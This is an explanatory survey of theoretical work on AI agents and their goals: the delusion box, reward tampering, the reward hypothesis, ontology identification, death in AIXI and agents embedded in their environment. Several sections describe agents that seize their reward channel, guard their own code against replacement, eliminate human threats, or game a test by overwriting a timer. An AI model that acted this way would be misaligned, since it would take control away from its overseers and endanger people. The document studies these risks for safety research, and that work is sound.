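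Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But people usually want an agent to do something other than learn. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes this criticism, calling the agent's utility and horizon functions "very specialized", and looks for a remedy that works for many kinds of agent. A knowledge-seeking agent's design gives it no reason to tidy a room, for example, or to avoid damaging the room if it would learn something by doing so.

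### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the first stage, using the box carried no risk for the agent. Ring and Orseau's second stage stores the agent's program in the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the program. Each action now has a third component, the program that the agent proposes to run next, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. An agent can therefore die, in the sense that something else takes over its choices.

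For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent. Its utility is 1 at every step when its code is the original code and 0 otherwise, and it counts the next m steps equally, as the reward-seeker does. They argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent under these conditions:

- Only two programs can ever run: the original agent and a "simpleton" that repeats one action and makes the box report a reward of 0.
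- The agent can falsify its reward without losing any information, because the true reward remains visible in another part of the observation.
- Both agents already know the true environment and do not have to learn it.

While the original program runs, it sets the box to 1 and receives the maximum reward. If the simpleton replaces the program, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is how the survival agent's utility is defined. The two agents have the same utility and the same horizon, so they make the same choices. The room and the bridge now affect the reward-seeker's decisions only if they affect its chances of staying intact.

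The argument works only because the replacement program is a simpleton. If it also set the box to 1, the original agent would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to protect its code. Ring and Orseau nonetheless think that, beyond this special case, real reward-seeking agents with access to a delusion box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, although they give proofs where they can.

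They also expect a learning agent to end up behaving like one that knows the environment, but another of their results gives some reason to doubt this. One possible environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful for survival.

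The other agents face harder choices. The goal-seeker and the predictor blind themselves when they use the box, but they may need to see threats coming. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then switch the box on. It might also decide to pursue the goal without the box. The predictor has to choose between making prediction errors while it learns about dangers and predicting perfectly without knowing what is about to happen. The knowledge-seeker also needs to protect its code, since a simpleton would not explore intelligently. But staying intact does not by itself bring new knowledge, so the knowledge-seeker does not turn into a survival agent.

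### How an agent could find out where its reward comes from

Ring and Orseau assume the agent believes in the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne explain how an agent could form such a belief by experiment. Cohen and Hutter summarize the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic device that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward.

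The display removes the problem of measuring what people want, but the agent still has to work out what its reward depends on. Its past rewards have matched both the number on the display and the number in the camera's view. To test which number determines the reward, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number between the display and the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the agent learns that its reward depends only on what the camera sees.

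The test can be worthwhile even if the agent strongly doubts the camera hypothesis. Suppose the display shows 0.6, the paper says 1, and setting up the paper reduces the reward by 0.1 once. The agent loses 0.1 if the reward depends on the display, but gains 0.4 per step, or 400 over the next 1,000 steps, if it depends on the camera. The test therefore raises the expected reward when the camera hypothesis has a probability above 0.1/400, or 1 in 4,000. In this set-up the camera hypothesis is true, because the number reaches the computer only through the camera.

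The full argument, which ends in catastrophe for humanity, rests on six assumptions. In outline, they are:

1. An advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis that its designers prefer.
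4. It can test the hypotheses without risking much reward.
5. Some course of action would give the agent enough power to secure its reward against human interference.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a contest for that power.

The first four lead to the conclusion that the agent will take control of its input. The other two concern what it does next. According to The Conversation article, the agent would keep trying to raise the probability that its camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce these risks further. The agent has no competing use for the energy, so it would pursue even tiny improvements and leave nothing for humans. Once the agent controls its reward, its main task is to protect that control by guarding its camera, just as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker guards its code.

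In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely the assumptions are to fail. He was least sure of the second, third and fourth, giving each a 25% to 40% chance of failing for roughly a third or more of very advanced agents. After including other ways to avoid disaster, such as laws against dangerous designs, he put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 61%. He chose numbers he considered optimistic, but they are personal judgments and do not follow from the 2022 paper.

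### Do trained systems seek reward?

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but a system trained with rewards may not. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A system trained this way might come to value eating pizza, for example, without valuing the reward signal that followed each slice. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose the signal alone over the pizza alone. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without planning through a model of the world. His objection therefore doesn't apply to Ring and Orseau's arguments about AIXI-like agents.

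Cohen replied that an agent cannot collect reward well in unfamiliar settings unless it tries to. He imagined an agent that plays one new video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and do it. Once it had learned this strategy, it would at least consider using it elsewhere. When his critics pointed out that humans do not maximize their brains' reward signals, he answered that humans have innate instincts and also learn from reward.

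The reply supports the claim that capable agents will model the source of their reward, but it does not settle what they will want. A person can know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it, and a player can chase a high score without wanting to get it by cheating. Turner's view is also not the consensus. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of learning algorithms.

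In a later essay, Turner separated two behaviors that people often call reward hacking. A language model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test is gaming the task specification, which happens often. A model that tampers with its reward signal for the sake of the reward itself is optimizing reward, which he says researchers have hardly seen. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude in stages towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

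Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models learn about reward from text before anyone uses reward to train them. He had overlooked the possibility that training could then reinforce their existing thoughts about reward. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer unless someone aims for one.

Readers questioned how clear his distinction is. One reply to *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* mentions a model that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. Another reader replied that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function and not part of it. On that reading, the model gamed the task. But overwriting the timer also resembles putting the paper in front of the camera, since it changed the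 measurement and not the thing being measured. Evidence that models seldom edit their reward functions is therefore weaker evidence that they will leave their other inputs alone.

### The step to catastrophe and ways to avoid it

Even an agent that wants control of its input might not go to catastrophic lengths to get it. Thorstad argues that writers on AI risk often move too quickly from the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent would seize power whatever the consequences. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This objection is plausible for trained systems with several goals, but it does not apply to a pure reward-maximizer, which has no other values to weigh against its reward.

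In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen proposes several kinds of agents to which his argument would not apply, including agents that imitate humans and agents that plan only for the short term. An agent that counts only the next few rewards has little reason to build a fortress that would protect its camera for centuries.

A pessimistic agent might never run the test with the paper. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by the least favorable of its plausible models of the world. If one model predicts that seizing the reward channel will displease the operators and bring little reward, the agent gives that plan a low value, even if another model predicts the maximum reward. This works only if the agent still considers the unfavorable model plausible. *Superintelligent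 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding the problem by building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

Changing what an agent maximizes can remove its incentive to tamper with its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies such designs, including agents that judge outcomes by their beliefs about the world instead of by the observations they receive.

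## Goals about the world instead of rewards

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses the delusion box because its goal refers only to a number it receives. Several theorists keep the standard model's actions and percepts but replace the reward with a utility function over histories or states of the world. This change would add little if rewards could express every goal.

### The reward hypothesis

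Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis states that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) formalized this claim and worked out exactly when it is true.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" represents a goal as a ranking of histories and of gambles between them. These histories contain observations and actions but no rewards. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, the gambles it produces always rank at least as high. The reward hypothesis holds for a goal if some reward function ranks all policies in the same way. The reward may depend only on the latest observation and action, which also determine how much to discount later rewards.

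Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward function exists exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility.

1. Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
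4. Continuity: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four axioms guarantee a utility function over histories. A theorist can then define the reward at each step as the change in utility since the previous step, but computing this reward may require remembering the whole history. The fifth axiom ensures that it can be computed from the latest step alone.

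### Goals that break the axioms

David Abel and colleagues had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no reward function of this kind. In one of their examples, an agent should act differently in two situations, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which. A robot has such a task if it passes through two rooms and should switch on the light in exactly one of them. In the second room, leaving the light off must earn more reward than switching it on if the first light is on, and less if the first light is off. A reward that depends only on what happens in the second room cannot meet both conditions. This goal breaks the fifth axiom, but a reward function can express it if the robot can see in the second room whether the first light is on.

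Extra memory does not help with goals that violate independence, such as having a robot deliver as many packages as possible while using at most 10 units of charge on average.

| Plan | Packages | Charge | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 14 | No |
| C | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 4.5 | 9 | Yes |

Plan A is better than plan B, which uses too much charge. But a coin toss between B and C is better than one between A and C, so mixing each plan with C reverses the ranking. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that goals with constraints can violate independence. No utility function over histories can represent such a ranking, so no reward function can either.

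In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question whether goals should have to satisfy the axioms. The completeness axiom requires us to say whether a walk on the beach is better than breakfast, or happiness better than justice. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. The independence axiom rules out some risk-averse goals. Without rejecting rewards, Abel and colleagues ask researchers to recognize what they give up by writing a goal as a reward function, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints or logical conditions.

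Even a goal that satisfies all five axioms may not be about the world. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that an agent that receives only a stream of observations can only have goals about that stream. The robot can receive the same images whether it tidies a room or tapes a photograph of a tidy room over its camera. The actions differ, so a reward function could penalize the taping, but the designer would have to foresee every such trick. Bowling and colleagues also cover goals about a designer's observations instead of the agent's. This helps when the designer can see the actual room, but the reward still reaches the agent through a channel the agent may be able to control.

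### Scoring a model of the environment

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that an agent should score its model of the environment instead of its observations. He uses his dogs, who are out of sight, as an example. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by this mental model. Watching a film changes what he sees but not his beliefs about the dogs.

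The agent first learns the program q that best explains its history. This program has internal states that the agent may not observe directly. The utility function scores these states, and the agent averages the scores according to how likely each sequence of states is:

u(h) = Σ P(z given h and q) · u_q(h, z), summed over possible sequences z of internal states.

The designer does not know in advance which program q the agent will learn, so the designer writes the goal as a description, and the agent looks for the part of q that fits it.

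In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a bit s, which it sets at random every four steps. The agent normally observes s, but it can switch on a delusion box and choose what to observe instead. At each step, the agent also guesses the next value of s and gets a utility of 1 if the guess is right.

1. During a training period, the agent switches the box on for a step or two and then off again. The observation returns to its earlier value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value. The agent's model therefore treats s and the observation as separate variables.
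2. The designer has described the target of the guess as "the environment variable that is observed". In the learned model, this description fits s.
3. With the box off, the agent can predict s correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth. Its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.
4. With the box always on, the agent learns nothing about s and averages 0.5.

If the utility function compared the guess with the observation instead of with s, the agent could use the box to make every observation match its guess and score 1 each time. Comparing the guess with s removes this incentive.

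However, the agent has a reason to look at the world only when looking improves its predictions. One look after each draw is enough, so the agent would lose nothing by leaving the box on for the other three steps. More generally, Hibbard acknowledges that an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs observations, so a model-based utility function gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate.

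He also considers whether the agent might replace its utility function with one that the box could satisfy. He proves that it will not if the environment cannot read or change the agent's program and the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement by its current standards. Ring and Orseau's second stage violates the first condition because the environment can rewrite the agent.

The method depends on prior knowledge of the environment. If the designer's description fits nothing in the learned model, or fits several things, the agent has no clear goal. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to describe, say, a particular person and that person's health. He argues from two examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid the delusion box. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he adds that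 an agent with an inaccurate model faces simpler dangers than self-delusion. For example, he might shoot himself in the head if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Finding diamonds in a program

Hibbard's example has only a few variables, and one of them is exactly what the designer had in mind. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, so finding the part that matches the designer's idea is much harder. Soares illustrates this with the goal of creating as much diamond as possible, which seems easy to define. The score is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time.

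A program that predicts AIXI's percepts need not contain anything labeled "carbon". To count diamonds, the utility function would have to identify which patterns of symbols on the program's tape represent atoms and which represent bonds between them. This is the problem of ontology identification, where a model's ontology is the set of things it uses to describe the world. Accurate predictions do not solve this problem, because two programs can return the same percepts and still represent different amounts of diamond.

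A designer could try to avoid the problem by allowing only hypotheses with clearly labeled atoms. But if the designer believed that atoms were indivisible, experiments would later reveal nuclei and quantum effects that no simple hypothesis of this kind could explain. The simplest allowed hypothesis that fits the data might be a universe of indivisible atoms containing a huge computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer and ignore the diamonds in front of it.

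Soares expects an accurate quantum model to contain something that corresponds to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and have many borderline cases. For instance, carbon atoms can have different numbers of neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons does not specify whether all these atoms count.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes an automatic way, for very small models, to translate an agent's utility function from the states of its old model to those of a newly adopted one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states and specifies how each action changes the state and what the agent's sensors report in each state.

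The method uses a map φ that translates each state of the new model into probabilities for the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. A second map translates in the other direction, and the two are adjusted together. Ideally, translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as taking the action in the new model. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the maps that minimize the total.

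His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The last column of the table applies his map to another possible goal, standing in the third of the original four cells.

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
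|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates intuitively to standing at the new right end. The other goal is ambiguous because the designer might have meant the third cell from the left, which is still cell 3, or the cell next to the right end, which is now cell 4. The method favors cell 4 because of the structure of the two models, and it uses no information about what the designer meant.

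De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it requires too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the search found several local optima, and he reported the best result from ten runs. Soares calls this work preliminary and regards the problem as open.

A later theorem identifies concepts for which a translation must exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever that variable is. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium illustrates the required conditions. Any one of several well-separated portions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature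 is known, the details of one portion reveal nothing more about the others.

Both agents' variables must account for everything the portions have in common. All the portions share the same temperature, so the second agent's variable must determine it. The second agent could also use the complete state of a single portion as its hidden variable, so a concept that always translates must be recoverable from any one portion. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient, and that approximate versions of them give approximate translations.

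Being made of diamond may roughly qualify, since any sizable piece of a large diamond reveals what the rest is made of. But many sets of observations have no hidden variable that meets the conditions. The theorem also provides no method for finding the matching concept inside an unfamiliar program. It applies only when the two models agree about the observations, and new theories often change the predictions, as the fifth cell of the corridor does.

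### AIXI with a general utility function

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) generalizes AIXI to maximize a wide class of functions of its history of actions and percepts, which makes rewards optional. Hibbard's utility functions are also functions of the history, since the agent infers its model from what it has done and seen. Wyeth and Hutter's generalization does not solve ontology identification, because someone who wants diamonds still has to write a function that works out from the history how much diamond exists.

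A utility function over infinite histories gives no score to a history that ends. Such histories arise because the universal prior includes programs that stop returning percepts, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The problem is easy to miss when utility is a sum of rewards, because a history that ends then has an obvious score, the sum so far.

Wyeth and Hutter describe two ways to interpret the break. On the death interpretation, the agent's history ends there, and the designer has to assign utilities to finite histories too. On the ignorance interpretation, the world continues but the hypothesis makes no further predictions about it.

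### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) developed the death interpretation in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They define death as a step at which the environment returns no percept, after which the agent cannot act again. Death, like any other ending in the standard model, has the same value as receiving a reward of 0 forever.

In the usual setting, where the interaction never ends, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change an agent's choices, but it can reverse them when the agent can die and death counts as 0. If one action leads to certain death and another to a reward of 0.3 at every step, the agent avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the 0.3 into −0.7 but leaves death at 0, so the agent now chooses to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards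 are never negative and some other action has positive value, and seeks certain death if all rewards are negative.

They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction would also pose risks, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a major design challenge.

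AIXI can learn how dangerous its environment is only from steps that it survives. If it starts with equal weight on two hypotheses that differ only in the risk of death, which is zero under one and 10% per step under the other, its initial estimate of the risk is 5% per step. After it survives 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis is 0.9²⁰/(1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 11%, and the estimated risk is about 1.1%, even if the true risk is 10%.

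Martin and colleagues prove that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on its actual path goes to zero if it keeps surviving. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, AIXI may never jump off a cliff, and so never gain any evidence that jumping is safe.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of dying. A program may stop producing predictions because it models the world poorly, even though the world continues. On the ignorance interpretation, the hypothesis therefore stands for a set of probability distributions, each of which spreads the missing probability differently over the possible continuations.

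Wyeth and Hutter turn this set into a single value with the Choquet integral, which here gives every history that breaks off the lowest utility that any continuation could have. For example, suppose a hypothesis gives probability 0.8 to histories with utility 0.9 and stops predicting with probability 0.2, at a point from which the final utility could be anywhere between 0.3 and 1. The Choquet value is then 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.78. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of imprecise beliefs, uses similar worst-case reasoning.

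If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value then equals AIXI's standard value, so the two interpretations lead to the same choices. The choices can differ when the lowest possible reward is not 0.

This happens in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^−t.

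- Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
- Always taking action 2 has a standard value of 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because the agent receives the reward at step t with probability 2^−t and then multiplies it by the same number.
- The Choquet value of always taking action 2 is higher. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after a break still gives a reward of 1 at every step. These imagined rewards add another 2/3, for a total of 4/3.

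The standard agent therefore prefers the safe policy, while the supposedly pessimistic agent prefers the risky one. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards, even if no action ever produces it, would lower the risky policy's value back to 2/3. So a designer who uses the Choquet integral has to be careful about which outcomes the model allows, including those that never occur.

### Optimal policies and computability

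Some utility functions have no optimal policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes action 1 at step t, and no other reward. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing. To rule out such cases, they require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

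Discounted sums of rewards satisfy this condition. A utility of 1 for keeping a room tidy forever and 0 for failing does not, because a single untidy moment at any time would reduce it to 0. The theorem does not cover this goal, although a best policy may still exist in particular environments.

The ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to it, even if we can't tell how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value of the best policy is lower semicomputable when the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and the agent's beliefs about the environment are also lower semicomputable. When the program finds that a history continues, it replaces the worst case with something at least as good, so the estimate never has to fall. Under the death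 interpretation with negative rewards, finding that a history continues can lower the estimate, and the value function is not lower semicomputable in general.

The advantage does not directly improve the known approximations to AIXI, which rely on a weaker property. It can help prove that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of AIXItl's proof system. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. One alternative is to follow Solomonoff and rescale the remaining predictions to add up to one, but Wyeth and Hutter have not found a philosophical justification for any particular way of doing this.

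## Agents stored in and computed by their environment

Giving an agent a utility function changes its goal, but in most models its program still runs outside the world. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the program into the world in three stages. First, the agent has limited time and memory and can rewrite itself. Next, the environment can also read and change the agent's code. Finally, the environment also runs that code. Each stage has an equation for the value of an agent, and the last is the shortest because it no longer includes actions or observations.

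### Limits on time and memory

AIXI would compute forever and never act. Orseau and Ring therefore use bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell defined in 1995. A program is bounded optimal if, of all the programs that can run on a given machine, it does best on average over a set of environments. The machine runs the program for a fixed time on each turn, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine sends a default action and the program continues computing on the next turn.

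Suppose the default action is worth 0.1. A careful program needs five turns to find an action worth 0.9, so it averages (4 · 0.1 + 0.9)/5 = 0.26 per turn. A quick program that finds an action worth 0.6 on every turn does better on this machine, but the careful program would do better on a machine five times as fast.

Orseau and Ring combine this idea with the Legg-Hutter score. On each turn, a program has t̃ computing steps and l̃ bits of memory, which must hold its code as well as its data. It outputs an action aₜ and the program πₜ₊₁ that will run on the next turn. Its value is

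V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(aₜ, πₜ₊₁ given oₜ₋₁) · Σ ρ(oₜ given h and aₜ) · [γₜ u(haₜoₜ) + V(πₜ₊₁, haₜoₜ)].

The first sum covers all pairs of an action and a next program, and the second covers all observations.

- h is the history of actions and observations before step t, and haₜoₜ is the same history with the latest step added.
- πₜ(aₜ, πₜ₊₁ given oₜ₋₁) is the probability that the current program outputs this action and this next program. The program receives only the last observation, so it has to write anything else it wants to remember into the next program.
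- ρ gives the probability of each observation. It can be a universal prior, adjusted for whatever the designers know about the world.
- u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1.

The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among those that fit the limits. No algorithm can find it in general, but the program itself is computable.

Under this equation, a program's value depends on the successors it chooses as well as its actions. For example, suppose only two steps count, each with weight 1/2. One program scores 1 on the first step but only 0.2 on the second because its code is slow, for a weighted total of 0.6. Another spends most of the first step improving its code, so it scores 0.4 and then 1, for a weighted total of 0.7.

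The Heating Up game still does not fit this model, because ρ depends on the agent's actions but not on its programs.

### Code that the environment can rewrite

Orseau and Ring call the agent in the second stage space-embedded, because its code and memory occupy space in the environment. The code still runs on an infinitely fast computer outside the environment, as it does in Ring and Orseau's argument that a reward-seeker can behave like a survival agent. This stage does not yet include the limits t̃ and l̃.

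The agent's output aₜ now has two parts, an ordinary action a′ₜ and a proposed next program π′ₜ₊₁. The environment's output oₜ consists of an ordinary observation o′ₜ and the program πₜ₊₁ that will actually run. The value is

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(aₜ given o′ₜ₋₁) · Σ ρ(oₜ given h and aₜ) · [γₜ u(haₜoₜ) + V(πₜ₊₁, haₜoₜ)].

This equation resembles the first, but the environment now determines πₜ₊₁ and need not use the agent's proposal. Orseau and Ring then remove the separate actions and observations.

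1. The environment can write an observation, such as a camera image, directly into the agent's memory. The memory is part of πₜ₊₁, so the environment does not need to send anything else.
2. The agent can leave a command for its motors in the same memory, where the environment can read it. The agent's whole output is then a proposed state of its memory and code, which they write as π′ₜ.
3. The history h becomes the sequence π₁π′₁π₂π′₂…, as the agent and the environment take turns writing to the same block of memory.

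The equation is now

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′ₜ) · Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ given hπₜπ′ₜ) · [γₜ u(hπₜπ′ₜπₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, hπₜπ′ₜ)].

An agent in this setting can, in principle, predict changes to itself. For example, it might expect its engineers to install a new sensor next week, along with the code to use it. AIXI cannot represent such a prediction because its hypotheses are only about its percepts.

An environment that can read the agent's code can give a particular agent lower rewards than others. For every reward-seeking agent π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives π a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. π gets no reward whatever it does, whereas in Hutter's pair of environments for the standard model, an agent could get the full reward by choosing the right first action.

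This result does not make the best agent undefined, because V averages over environments. An environment that singles out π must contain or compute a description of π, so a universal prior gives that environment little weight unless π is simple.

### Can an agent trust its memory?

In a companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's record of the past but not its code. An agent can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the actions in the record. But an environment can forge a record that contains only actions the agent would have taken. It lets the agent act for a while, erases the second half of the new record, changes the last remaining observation and continues from there.

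A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could still alter a reward-seeking agent's memory infinitely often without detection. Such an agent eventually behaves predictably, so the environment can give it a false past that fits its behavior. They expect a knowledge-seeking agent to be harder to deceive because its actions stay unpredictable. Encrypting the record would not work in every environment, since some give the agent no way to change its own memory.

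They also prove that some environments require random behavior. One environment resets the agent's memory to the same state at the end of the first and second steps, and records the agent's second action. From then on, the agent gets a reward of 1 for any other action. If it repeats the recorded action, it gets 0 and the environment resets its memory again. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it gets 0 forever. With two possible actions, an agent that chooses by coin toss averages 1/2. In the standard model, by contrast, a deterministic agent such as AIXI can always be optimal.

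An agent that knows its memory may be false does not know the current time step. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose judging each environment by how likely it is to produce the current memory state m at any step, with earlier steps counting more. Suppose step t has weight 2^−t. Environment A has prior weight 1/4 and produces m only at steps 1 and 2, which gives 1/4 · (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/16. Environment B has prior weight 1/2 and produces m only at step 3, which gives 1/2 · 1/8 = 1/16. A is now three times as likely as B, although it started with half the weight.

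### Code that the environment runs

In the second stage, an outside computer works out πₜ(π′ₜ) at no cost to the world. The third stage removes this computer. The environment now determines how the agent's memory changes while the program runs, just as it determines everything else, so ρ replaces πₜ in the equation. One step for the agent and one for the environment merge into a single step, which leaves

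V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ given π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where the sum covers all possible next states πₜ. The best agent is the initial state π₁ of at most l̃ bits with the highest V(π₁). Orseau and Ring call it space-time-embedded, because the environment supplies its computing time as well as its memory.

This definition maximizes only once, over the initial state, whereas AIXI's action rule maximizes at every future step. Everything after the initial state follows from ρ. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice, and they note that the programmers are also part of the environment.

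The limit t̃ is no longer necessary because the environment determines how much computing the agent can do. The initial program still needs a length limit, l̃, because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. For instance, it could contain a prepared response to every possible situation. In practice, l̃ is the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. Later states are not subject to l̃, so the agent can grow by taking over more memory or copying itself to other machines.

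The Heating Up game fits this model. If ρ describes the computer, the box and the thermometer, a program that works on the hash warms the computer and destroys the prizes, even if it sends the same action as a program that does no work.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on the states of its eight neighbors. The agent starts as a square of cells whose states the designer chooses, so a limit of 10,000 bits allows a square of 100 by 100. The cells outside the square can start in any state. One pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, may come from outside and destroy it.

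In this example, suppose the heart is a block of four live cells, which never changes if nothing touches it, and only the first 1,000 steps count. With probability 1/2, no glider comes. Otherwise, one arrives at step 100 along one of four equally likely paths and destroys the heart unless something stops it. The designer can guard a path with an "eater", a pattern that absorbs a glider and returns to its original shape.

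| Initial pattern | Steps survived, no glider | Average steps survived, glider | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart alone | 1,000 | 100 | 550 |
| Heart and one eater | 1,000 | 325 | 662.5 |
| Heart and four eaters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

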